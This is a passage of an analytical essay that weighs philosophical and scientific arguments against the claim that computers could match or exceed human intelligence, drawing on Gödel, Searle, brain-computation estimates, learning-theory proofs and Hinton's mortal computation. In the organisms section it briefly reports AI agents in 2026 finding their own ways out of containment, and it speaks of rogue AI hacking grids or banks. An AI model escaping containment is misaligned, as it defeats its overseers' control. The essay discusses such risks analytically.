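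Chalmers traces the contradiction to a different assumption, that I know that I am sound. He shows that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction for any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic, whether or not it is a computer. Take a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would be inconsistent. If I am certain that I am consistent, I can conclude that I do not believe G. But that is G, so now I do believe it, and I have contradicted myself. A reasoner may therefore be consistent but cannot be unassailably certain of it. *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), a recent defense of Lucas and Penrose, concludes that human thought is either non-algorithmic or inconsistent. This overlooks the possibility Chalmers defends, that human thought is algorithmic and consistent but cannot establish its own consistency.

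Penrose responds by restricting the argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. G is not a statement of that type, so a reasoner who judges only such statements can trust itself without running into Chalmers's problem. Logicians have since tried to make the argument precise, with little success. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it needs unusually permissive notions of truth and provability, and built a formal system that supplies them. According to *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Koellner judged two of the steps illegitimate. The same article defends both steps but still doesn't find the argument conclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization of the argument. A less direct version works, but only by exploiting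 what the article calls a pathological feature.

In the newest contribution, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency in an older sense, due to David Hilbert, that concerns only actual, finite proofs. Gödel's second theorem is usually taken to mean that no consistent system can prove its own consistency, and Lucas relied on this when he wrote that minds, unlike machines, can vouch for themselves. Artemov observes that the standard formula for consistency also covers "nonstandard" numbers, which lie beyond all the ordinary ones and do not encode real proofs. He gives a procedure that takes any candidate proof and shows, within arithmetic, that it does not prove a contradiction. Arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works.

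The result removes the contrast Lucas drew between minds and machines, and Artemov writes that it dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument. But the Gödel sentence is still unprovable, as Artemov agrees, so anyone who accepted Lucas's third step could repeat it. The older objection, that people don't know that they are consistent, is stronger.

Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, their argument poses very little trouble for Bengio. It is relevant to him because it is about behavior, specifically something that a machine cannot produce. But Lucas grants that engineers may build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mindlike behavior, and that it may surpass people "in nearly all respects". He denies only that a machine can ever do everything, and he calls the question it cannot answer "niggling". Hacking a power grid does not require recognizing the truth of one's own Gödel sentence.

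Penrose makes a larger claim, that human understanding in general is beyond computation. If so, a computer might fall short in strategy and invention too. But Gödel's theorem does not establish Penrose's claim. It shows that there are things a system can never prove, even with unlimited time, whereas a person says and does only a finite number of things in a lifetime. David Boyer, a critic of Lucas, argued in 1983 that a programmer could therefore write a person's entire output into a machine. Lucas replied that the issue is what people could do in principle. That reply fairly defends his thesis about minds, but the danger from an AI depends on what it does in practice.

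### Noncomputable physics in neurons

If human thought is not computable and the brain is a physical object, some physical process in the brain must also be noncomputable. Penrose looked for one in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, and when the combination collapses, only one remains. Penrose holds that gravity causes the collapse and that no algorithm can reproduce the outcome. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells.

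The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum combinations to last. Stray interactions with surrounding molecules destroy them, a process physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this would take between 10<sup>-20</sup> and 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds in the brain. Neurons take around a thousandth of a second or longer to respond, so the combinations would disappear billions of times too quickly to affect a thought. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and estimated times of up to about a ten-thousandth of a second.

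Some experiments have studied microtubules, but they test a different part of the theory. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas. This suggests that the gas acts partly on microtubules. It is not evidence that microtubules have long-lived quantum states, let alone states that no computer could simulate. A conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though very slowly. Penrose's theory therefore requires undiscovered physics as well as a place in the brain for it to operate.

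The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that nothing in human performance looks like the work of a quantum computer. Quantum computers are good at a few tasks that defeat ordinary ones, such as quickly factoring large numbers, but people, like ordinary computers, are bad at these tasks. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computation should. He thinks a reader who isn't convinced by the argument from Gödel has little reason to accept Penrose's physics.

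### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) considers whether running a program is enough for understanding, leaving aside whether a computer could behave like a person. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and copies out the characters it prescribes as a reply. His answers read like a native speaker's. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a thought is *about* something.

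Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese, much as a brain understands English though no single neuron does. Searle responded by having the man memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he is the whole system. Searle argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can reply that his head now contains two sets of abilities that have no access to each other. Neither side has found a way to settle this without assuming what it wants to prove. Campero and colleagues add that it isn't clear which programs Searle has in view. A clerk with a rulebook is a good model of a program that manipulates symbols one at a time, but not of a large neural network.

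The rogue-AI case can leave the question open, as Chalmers does for emulated brains, because Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room gives excellent answers. If somebody passed in a request for a plan to break into a bank's computers, the room would return a plan as good as one from an expert who speaks Chinese. The bank would be in just as much danger even though nobody in the room understood the plan. Searle attacks only "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and not "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds.

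Searle also rejects the idea of a soul. His abstract says that "only a machine could think", and that the machine must be a brain or something with equivalent causal powers. This position, which he called biological naturalism, accepts that brains are biological machines but denies that a program is enough for a mind. Bengio suggests that anyone who rejects his premise must reject computational functionalism. Searle rejects functionalism but still has to accept the premise, because he grants that a computer could produce all the behavior it requires.

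### Seth's living brains

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends a newer form of the view, in which only living things, and perhaps not all of them, can be conscious. His doubts are about consciousness, which he takes to be whether it feels like anything to be a system, and not about intelligence, which he takes to be what a system can do.

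Seth argues from biology, and he directs many of his arguments at a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. If the person's behavior never changes, it seems strange to suppose that consciousness fades along the way. Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a buildup of damaging chemicals, so their signaling is not separate from their metabolism. Engineers deliberately keep a computer's software independent of its hardware, but brains evolved without that constraint, and Seth finds no sharp line between what a brain does and what it is.

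These are good reasons to expect that copying a brain in silicon would be extremely hard, so they count against the emulation route that Chalmers described in 2010. They don't apply to an AI that engineers train from scratch, because training one doesn't involve replacing neurons.

Seth suggests that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If it is necessary, and computers can't be conscious, then they can't have those forms of intelligence. But he names no dangerous ability that computers would therefore lack, and he thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow intelligence and consciousness to exist separately.

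Schwitzgebel separates two positions that people often confuse. One is that computers will never achieve some kind of sophisticated behavior that consciousness requires. The other is that they may achieve all of it and still feel nothing. Someone who takes the first position has to name the behavior and show that computers can't manage it. He uses frogs as a test case. If frogs are conscious, a defender of the first position must hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behavior and general abilities. Schwitzgebel grants that computers are not yet very good at acting in real time in a messy physical world, but sees no argument that they never will be. He suggests reading Searle as holding the second position, which doesn't conflict with Bengio's view.

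The published commentaries on Seth are mostly about whether he has found the right feature of life. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the general approach but thinks Seth overemphasizes prediction. According to an ambitious version of the theory that attracts Seth, everything an organism does serves to reduce surprise in its sensory input. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which lives for years in a den but must eventually leave it to find a mate, even though staying would minimize surprise.

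In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner objects more generally that most of the properties Seth links to life, such as continuous-time processing and hardware that is inseparable from what it computes, could soon appear in AI systems. Engineers are already working on several of them. Biological naturalists would then have to either accept that machines with these properties would be conscious or keep changing their criterion to some property that machines still lack. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, argues that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on the materials that can support consciousness. Seth himself thinks that artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

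### Organisms and complex systems

Some biologists and philosophers make the stronger claim that being alive is necessary for intelligence itself. In a 2024 paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues start from a problem that every organism faces, which is to pick out the few things that matter from the endlessly many it could attend to. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, in which somebody has already fixed what counts as an input, a permissible step and a solution. Organisms have to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before any algorithm can begin, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do this in general. They argue that organisms can because they constantly build and maintain themselves, which makes some things good or bad for them, while nothing is good or bad for a computer.

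One answer is again that a machine can do the same work in another way. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov using a very different method from his to find winning moves. The general point is correct, but chess is a poor example against Jaeger. Its rules fix every position and legal move in advance, so most of the work of deciding what matters is done before the computer starts playing.

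A better test is a task that nobody has fully specified, so that the system must work out for itself what is relevant. The organism argument implies that a system with no life of its own will fail at this. The incidents of summer 2026 that Bengio described go against that prediction, because nobody would call those AI agents alive, yet they found their own ways out of containment. Jaeger could say that the agents got their sense of what matters from people's writings and rewards, and did not develop it themselves. That may be true, and it may be a real difference between agents and organisms. But a sense of relevance acquired from people is enough to make a system dangerous if it works in unfamiliar situations.

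Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use mathematics to reach a similar conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). They argue from the difficulty of obtaining a brain's equations and starting conditions, and also from chaos. Campero and colleagues summarize a version of the argument about consciousness, in which the brain, body and environment influence one another chaotically, so that tiny differences grow into large ones. Engineers design computers to suppress such effects. A computer can also only approximate the equations that describe a chaotic system, and the approximation soon diverges from the real system.

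A simulated brain would drift away from the exact course the original takes, but that would not make it stupid, even if it happened after a second. A weather model cannot predict the exact weather in Toronto a month from now, yet the weather it produces is realistic. Two people who hear the same question also think different thoughts, and both may answer it well. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that intelligence depends on the brain's exact trajectory, and it is hard to see why it would.

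Landgrebe and Smith also argue against systems that learn from data instead of modeling the brain. They say that complex systems keep changing their behavior, so no set of past examples is representative of what such a system will do next, and a machine trained on those examples will fail when the behavior changes. Engineers constantly run into this weakness of machine learning. But people also learn from a past that the future may not resemble, and here too a machine would only have to cope as well as they do. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why people can learn from unrepresentative experience and machines can't.

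### Whether the brain is a computer, and who agrees

Neuroscientists disagree even about whether the brain is a computer, although Bengio said that there is a scientific consensus behind his premise. The comparison's appeal is partly historical. Seth recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of highly simplified neurons could carry out logical operations, and that researchers came to think of real nervous systems as computing machines. Seth calls the metaphor "an increasingly inconvenient fiction".

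In a 2022 paper, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued that a computer is a programmable machine, and that nobody has explained what the brain's program is or who programs it. In his view, saying that evolution or learning "programs" the brain only adds another metaphor. In another 2022 paper, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, responded to the general complaint that the brain is not a computer by arguing that the dispute is over what the word means. In computer science, they wrote, a computer is any physical machinery that can in theory compute every computable function. By that definition the brain is literally a computer, though it clearly isn't one in the everyday sense of a manufactured device that works through its inputs in sequence.

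Richards and Lillicrap are probably right that much of the disagreement is about words. But their definition requires only that the brain can compute everything that is computable, which means that brains can do whatever computers can do, given enough time and paper. Bengio needs the converse, that computers can do whatever brains can do, and a brain could satisfy the definition while also doing something no computer can. Brette's complaint does little to weaken Bengio's case, because a programmed machine might match the abilities of a brain even if the brain has no program.

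The evidence on what experts believe is patchy, and much of it comes from opponents of the majority view. Penrose complained in 1996 that hardly anyone seriously considered that his argument might be correct. Seth describes computational functionalism as widely accepted, often without discussion, and Kleiner writes that it is becoming the dominant assumption in much of consciousness science. Opponents have no motive to exaggerate its popularity, but they do have a motive to present it as unexamined.

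Surveys show less agreement. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, just over half accepted or leaned toward physicalism about the mind, and about a third leaned the other way. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, but only about a third of respondents favored it. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* were far more confident that computers could have experiences, but people who answer a survey on digital minds are likely to take the idea seriously already. Neither group is a sample of biologists, whose consensus Bengio invoked, and the questions were about minds and experience rather than intelligent behavior. A philosopher who rejects functionalism about consciousness may, like Searle, have no doubt that a computer could behave as intelligently as a person.

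## Whether people can find the design and afford to run it

Even if a computer can in principle do everything a brain does, someone must find the right program and be able to pay for the hardware to run it before anyone can build a rogue AI. The brain provides fairly good evidence about the cost of the hardware, because people can estimate how much computation a brain does per second. It provides weaker evidence about whether anyone will find the program.

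### How much computing a brain does

The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Joseph Carlsmith (2020) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts. He assumed that a powerful enough computer could perform any mental task a person can, and asked how many operations per second would be enough. An operation here is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

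He compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. As many bricks as the old bridge has would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, the brain can be evidence that some amount of computing is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

The simplest version of the count follows signals between neurons. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At each synapse the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. If the voltage gets high enough, the receiving neuron fires too. A computer can imitate the effect of one spike at one synapse by adding one number to another, which is a single operation. The sum is therefore:

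10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second

Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several older estimates used about that rate. Carlsmith uses a lower one, mostly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings also tend to overstate the average, because they capture the most active cells and miss many that rarely fire.

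One operation per spike may be too few. A spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar allows forty operations for that alone. Modeling how synapses change strength as a person learns may take more. A hundred operations per spike would raise the top of the estimate to 10<sup>17</sup>, and Carlsmith finds the range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible.

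Carlsmith checks this range against other methods. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the work of the retina with a billion calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such figures less weight, since the rest of the brain may not resemble the retina. Physics also suggests a ceiling, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain running on about 20 watts can therefore perform at most roughly 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second of the kind that erase information. Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a probability of under 10% that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

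Hardware has improved a great deal since he wrote. His example of a good chip was Nvidia's V100, which cost about $10,000 and did about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> of the 16-bit operations common in AI per second and rents for a few dollars an hour. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 H100s in one data center in Memphis.

| Operations per second | Estimate for the brain | Machine |
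|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Within the range of the simplest sum | One V100 chip |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Carlsmith's central judgment | One H100 chip |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Top of the range he finds plausible | 100 H100s |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | Ray Kurzweil's upper estimate, with complex neurons | 10,000 H100s |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | | xAI's 100,000 H100s |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that more is needed | A million H100s |

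Carlsmith's figures don't show that a single chip could run a human mind. He warns that they leave out memory and the speed at which a machine can move data. If each synapse needs one byte to record its strength, a brain's worth of synapses takes up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding them all would take about 1,250 to 12,500 chips. A company could afford that many, but they would cost thousands of dollars an hour instead of a few. A trained system might do the same work with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses, but the evidence for that would come from the trained system and have little to do with the brain.

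Most of the remaining dispute is about how much a single neuron does. The simple estimate assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A real neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites, and the effect of one input can depend on others arriving nearby. David Beniaguev and two colleagues tested how much this matters by training deep networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed networks of five to eight layers to predict its spikes to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer was enough. Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations for each spike at a synapse to cover effects in the dendrites, which gave 10<sup>19</sup>. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the random behavior of every molecule would take an infeasible 10<sup>43</sup>.

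Carlsmith's main answer is that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. Beniaguev's result suggests that reproducing the signals exactly takes a lot of computation, but nobody knows whether thinking requires each neuron to fire at exactly the right millisecond. The experts Carlsmith consulted often disagreed because some assumed a simple model was enough until somebody proved that it left out something important, while others assumed that all the biology mattered until somebody proved that it didn't. Neuroscientists can't yet provide either proof. Carlsmith also admits that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

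The complexity of neurons matters less to the rogue-AI case than it seems to. If neurons are a thousand times more complicated than assumed in the simple sum, imitating them takes a thousand times more computation, but an AI doesn't have to imitate neurons. And a large company could afford even Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second.

Running a mind also takes less computation than producing one. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions takes about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. For a person, the closest equivalent to training is growing up. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of thirty. Ten thousand H100s at full speed could do that many in a little over a day. But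 this calculation leaves out the computation needed to find the structure that a newborn's brain already has, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

### Twelve watts and a million watts

People sometimes argue that computers will never rival the brain because they use so much more energy. Bengio writes in his 2023 post that a human brain runs on about 12 watts, and a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip companies use to train LLMs, on the order of a million watts. If anything, he understates the difference, since a million watts allows only 100 watts per chip and an H100 GPU can draw 700.

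The two figures measure different things, because one brain serves one person, while the cluster trains a model that millions of people can then use. Running the cluster at a million watts for three months takes about 2.2 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what the brains of 700 people use by the age of thirty. That is a lot of energy to train one model, but the company has to pay for it only once.

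A large gap in efficiency would not make the finished system too expensive to run either. A computer that needed ten thousand times as much power as a brain to do the same work would draw 120 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $12 an hour, less than many workers earn. Energy would still limit how many such systems people could run, since a million of them would need 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average US electricity use. That would slow down an AI trying to make vast numbers of copies of itself.

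Bengio draws a different lesson from the comparison, which is that engineers may find designs that evolution never could. Evolution could only try brains that an animal could feed, and this may have kept it from reaching some good designs. Engineers don't have this limit and can use far more power. But Bengio also notes that evolution gave the brain useful *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others, and that AI systems still lack some of them. Engineers have had far less time than evolution to discover such biases.

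### What evolution's success shows

Engineers could avoid a search if they worked out the brain's design by studying it, but an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording suggests that this would be very difficult. In 2017 they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which was already known because people had designed it. If these methods fail on a simple chip with perfect data, they are unlikely to reveal the design of a brain soon.

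The remaining option is to search for a design, which is how evolution produced the brain. Chalmers's secondary argument was that people should be able to do this faster because they have foresight and evolution doesn't. Engineers can also borrow ideas and test a design in hours instead of generations. Aircraft are an encouraging example, since engineers built them without copying a bird's muscles or feathers. But evolution is still much better than engineers at some things, such as making machines that repair themselves.

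In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the more serious difficulty that Chalmers raised, which is that people would find that evolution had produced them however much luck it had taken. Intelligent life might arise on one suitable planet in a hundred, or on one in a trillion trillion. In a large enough universe there would be observers either way, and all of them would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet. People therefore can't infer from their own existence which of these universes they live in. If it is the second, evolution had luck that engineers can't count on repeating.

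Shulman and Bostrom found several ways to recover part of the argument. The best uses evidence from other animals. Humans could not exist to observe evolution unless their own ancestors had become intelligent, but they could exist even if octopuses and crows had not become clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Since then, both lines have independently produced animals that solve problems and learn flexibly. This would be a strange coincidence if the path from simple nerves to a clever animal required enormous luck. The evidence doesn't cover the step from clever animals to human intelligence, because only the human line has produced language or science.

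They also consider timing. Suppose intelligence required several extremely improbable steps, in sequence, before the planet became uninhabitable. On planets where all the steps happened in time, they would tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available period, however improbable each one was. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and everything from the first nervous systems to people developed in roughly the last 600 million years. That interval could include one or two such steps, but not many.

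Their remaining reply depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. More observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption favors the view that it does. But it would also favor any theory on which the universe is full of observers, even with no other evidence for that theory, and many philosophers think this is absurd.

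Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument survives largely intact. That seems right for the evolution of nervous systems, which matters most here. The least likely steps in the history of life may have been the origin of the first cell or of the first complex cell, but engineers don't need to repeat those because they start with working computers. They need only the steps that concern nervous systems, and other animals provide some evidence about most of these.

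We still can't tell from the argument how long the search will take. Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. Even the lower figure is ten billion times what a million H100s can do. Engineers need a much better method than evolution's, and they have chosen to train systems on examples of what people write and do.

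### A proof that learning cannot work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but claim to have proved that no one can produce a human-like system by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, the rogue-AI case loses the only method that seems likely to find the design soon.

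They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. The length *n* of the longest situation measures how complex the situations are. For each situation *s*, some set *B<sub>s</sub>* of all the possible behaviors *B* counts as human-like. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

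Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The first term on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are a hundred possible behaviors and five are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin *ε*(*n*). The margin may be tiny and may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success can't shrink faster than that either.

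Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easy for her in other ways. Her data contain no errors or irrelevant details, she can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. They reason that if the task is impossible under these conditions, it must also be impossible for real engineers with messy data.

The proof connects her task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The examples are strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. This can be hard because the labels may come from something like a secret code, so that they look random to anyone without the key even though a short program containing the key predicts them all. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the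 problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-hard problems in time that stays manageable as the problems grow, though nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Someone could give it the labeled strings as if they were situations and behaviors, then test the program it produced on new strings. If the program beat chance, a good program would exist, and if it repeatedly failed to, almost certainly none would. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building the system piece by piece would not help, because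 combining the pieces would also be intractable.

The reduction is sound, but the theorem covers much more than human behavior, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task with examples from human behavior, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer could sample from quickly, including secret codes. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such source, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that learns human behavior, and the theorem does not settle whether one exists.

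Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in it depends on the behavior being human, so it would equally "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging their brightness. Because some sources of examples are trivial to learn from and others impossibly hard, a proof about human behavior has to show that human behavior is one of the hard ones.

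Human behavior has a great deal of structure, so it doesn't look like a secret code. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their writing mostly follows grammar. A learning method with the right inductive biases can exploit such structure even if it would be useless on a secret code. Convolutional networks, for example, learn from images much more easily than a method without biases suited to the structure of natural images would. Children also learn how the people around them behave, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find biases that work as well.

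People can carry out any algorithm with enough patience, including those used for encryption, so one might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behavior is as hard to learn as any algorithm. Guerzhoy answers that people do such work with pen and paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier task. If the steps and the key are hidden, no learner could learn to predict the result, but a person watching from outside couldn't predict it either, so we would learn little about intelligence from that failure.

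Another problem is that van Rooij and colleagues set the bar so low. An LLM predicting the next word of an ordinary sentence does far better than guessing blindly among all the words it knows. They could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that today's systems will fail badly in untested situations. That may happen, but a result about growth in the long run doesn't specify the level of complexity at which these failures begin, which could be far beyond anything a dangerous AI would have to deal with.

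Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether learning will succeed. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest relied on the theorem again in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they wrote that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They did not address the objection about the source of the examples. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also from 2026, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they appeal to and finds that even those that can be made formal are far from proofs. A common reason, which also undermines the Ingenia Theorem, is that a task can be very hard in the worst case but manageable in the cases that come up.

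### Copying a brain

Emulation, the route in Chalmers's argument, would avoid the search for a design by copying one that already works. It would require a complete map of a brain's connections, called a connectome, and a good model of what each neuron and synapse does.

Maps of the brain's wiring have improved quickly. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a computer model of the fly's brain in which the neurons were very simple and all followed the same rule. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses, along with recordings of tens of thousands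 of its neurons made while the mouse watched videos.

A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that piece of cortex. Software traced most of the fly's neurons, but people still spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, so a human connectome is not feasible until software can do nearly all the checking.

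A map of the brain's connections, or connectome, is also not enough. Researchers have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. A connectome shows which neurons are connected but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect each other and how those effects change with experience. To learn this, researchers have to record the activity of living neurons, which they can do for only a small part of a mammal's brain at a time. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study, therefore treats recording activity, mapping connections and building models as separate problems.

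None of this affects the forecasts that put human-level AI within a few years or decades, since Bengio and Hinton based theirs on the progress of LLMs, which companies can train without scanning anyone's brain. AI will probably help brain mapping more than brain mapping helps AI, because people are unlikely to finish mapping a human brain without much better AI to trace the neurons.

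## Why a digital machine might pass the human level

Bengio expects that a computer able to learn as well as a person would become smarter than any person. Much of his reasoning comes from Hinton, who arrived at it in early 2023 while looking for ways to make AI use less energy. For fifty years, Hinton had thought AI would work better the more it resembled the brain. At an October 2023 panel of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (transcribed in CBMM, 2023), he said he no longer really believed this. He said digital systems were probably "just a better form of intelligence", one that could not have evolved because it takes so much energy.

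### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

The comparison starts in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper on training neural networks that Hinton released in December 2022. One section explains that keeping software separate from hardware requires every chip of a given type to behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power. In return, anyone can run the same program or set of weights on any of those chips.

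A machine that learns could do without this separation. Engineers could build cheap analog hardware, which computes with continuous quantities such as voltages, and let each device differ slightly from the next. Each device would then learn weights that suited its own circuits and were of little use in any other device. Hinton called this *mortal computation* because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Brains are mortal in the same sense. Copying the strengths of a French speaker's synapses into another person's brain would not teach that person French, because the two brains have different neurons and connections.

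Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. A mortal computation may be an ordinary one whose details no outsider fully knows, or it may use features of the hardware that no Turing machine has. Hinton's argument works even in the first case, because it requires only that nobody can copy what one brain has learned into another.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, draw almost the opposite lesson from the same idea. They argue that general intelligence may require mortal computation, because intelligent behavior is inseparable from an organism's struggle to keep existing. They also point out that in an ordinary computer, moving data between the processor and a separate memory chip takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic, and that hardware that computed inside its own memory would avoid this.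 That is a good reason to build such hardware, but it shows only that immortal computation uses a lot of energy, which companies have been willing to pay for.

### How copies pool what they learn

Hinton compared the two kinds of computation in a Cambridge talk on 25 May 2023, "Two Paths to Intelligence". According to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to mimic its outputs, and such education is "a slow and painful process". Digital computers can do something much faster:

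1. Engineers load exactly the same weights onto many computers.
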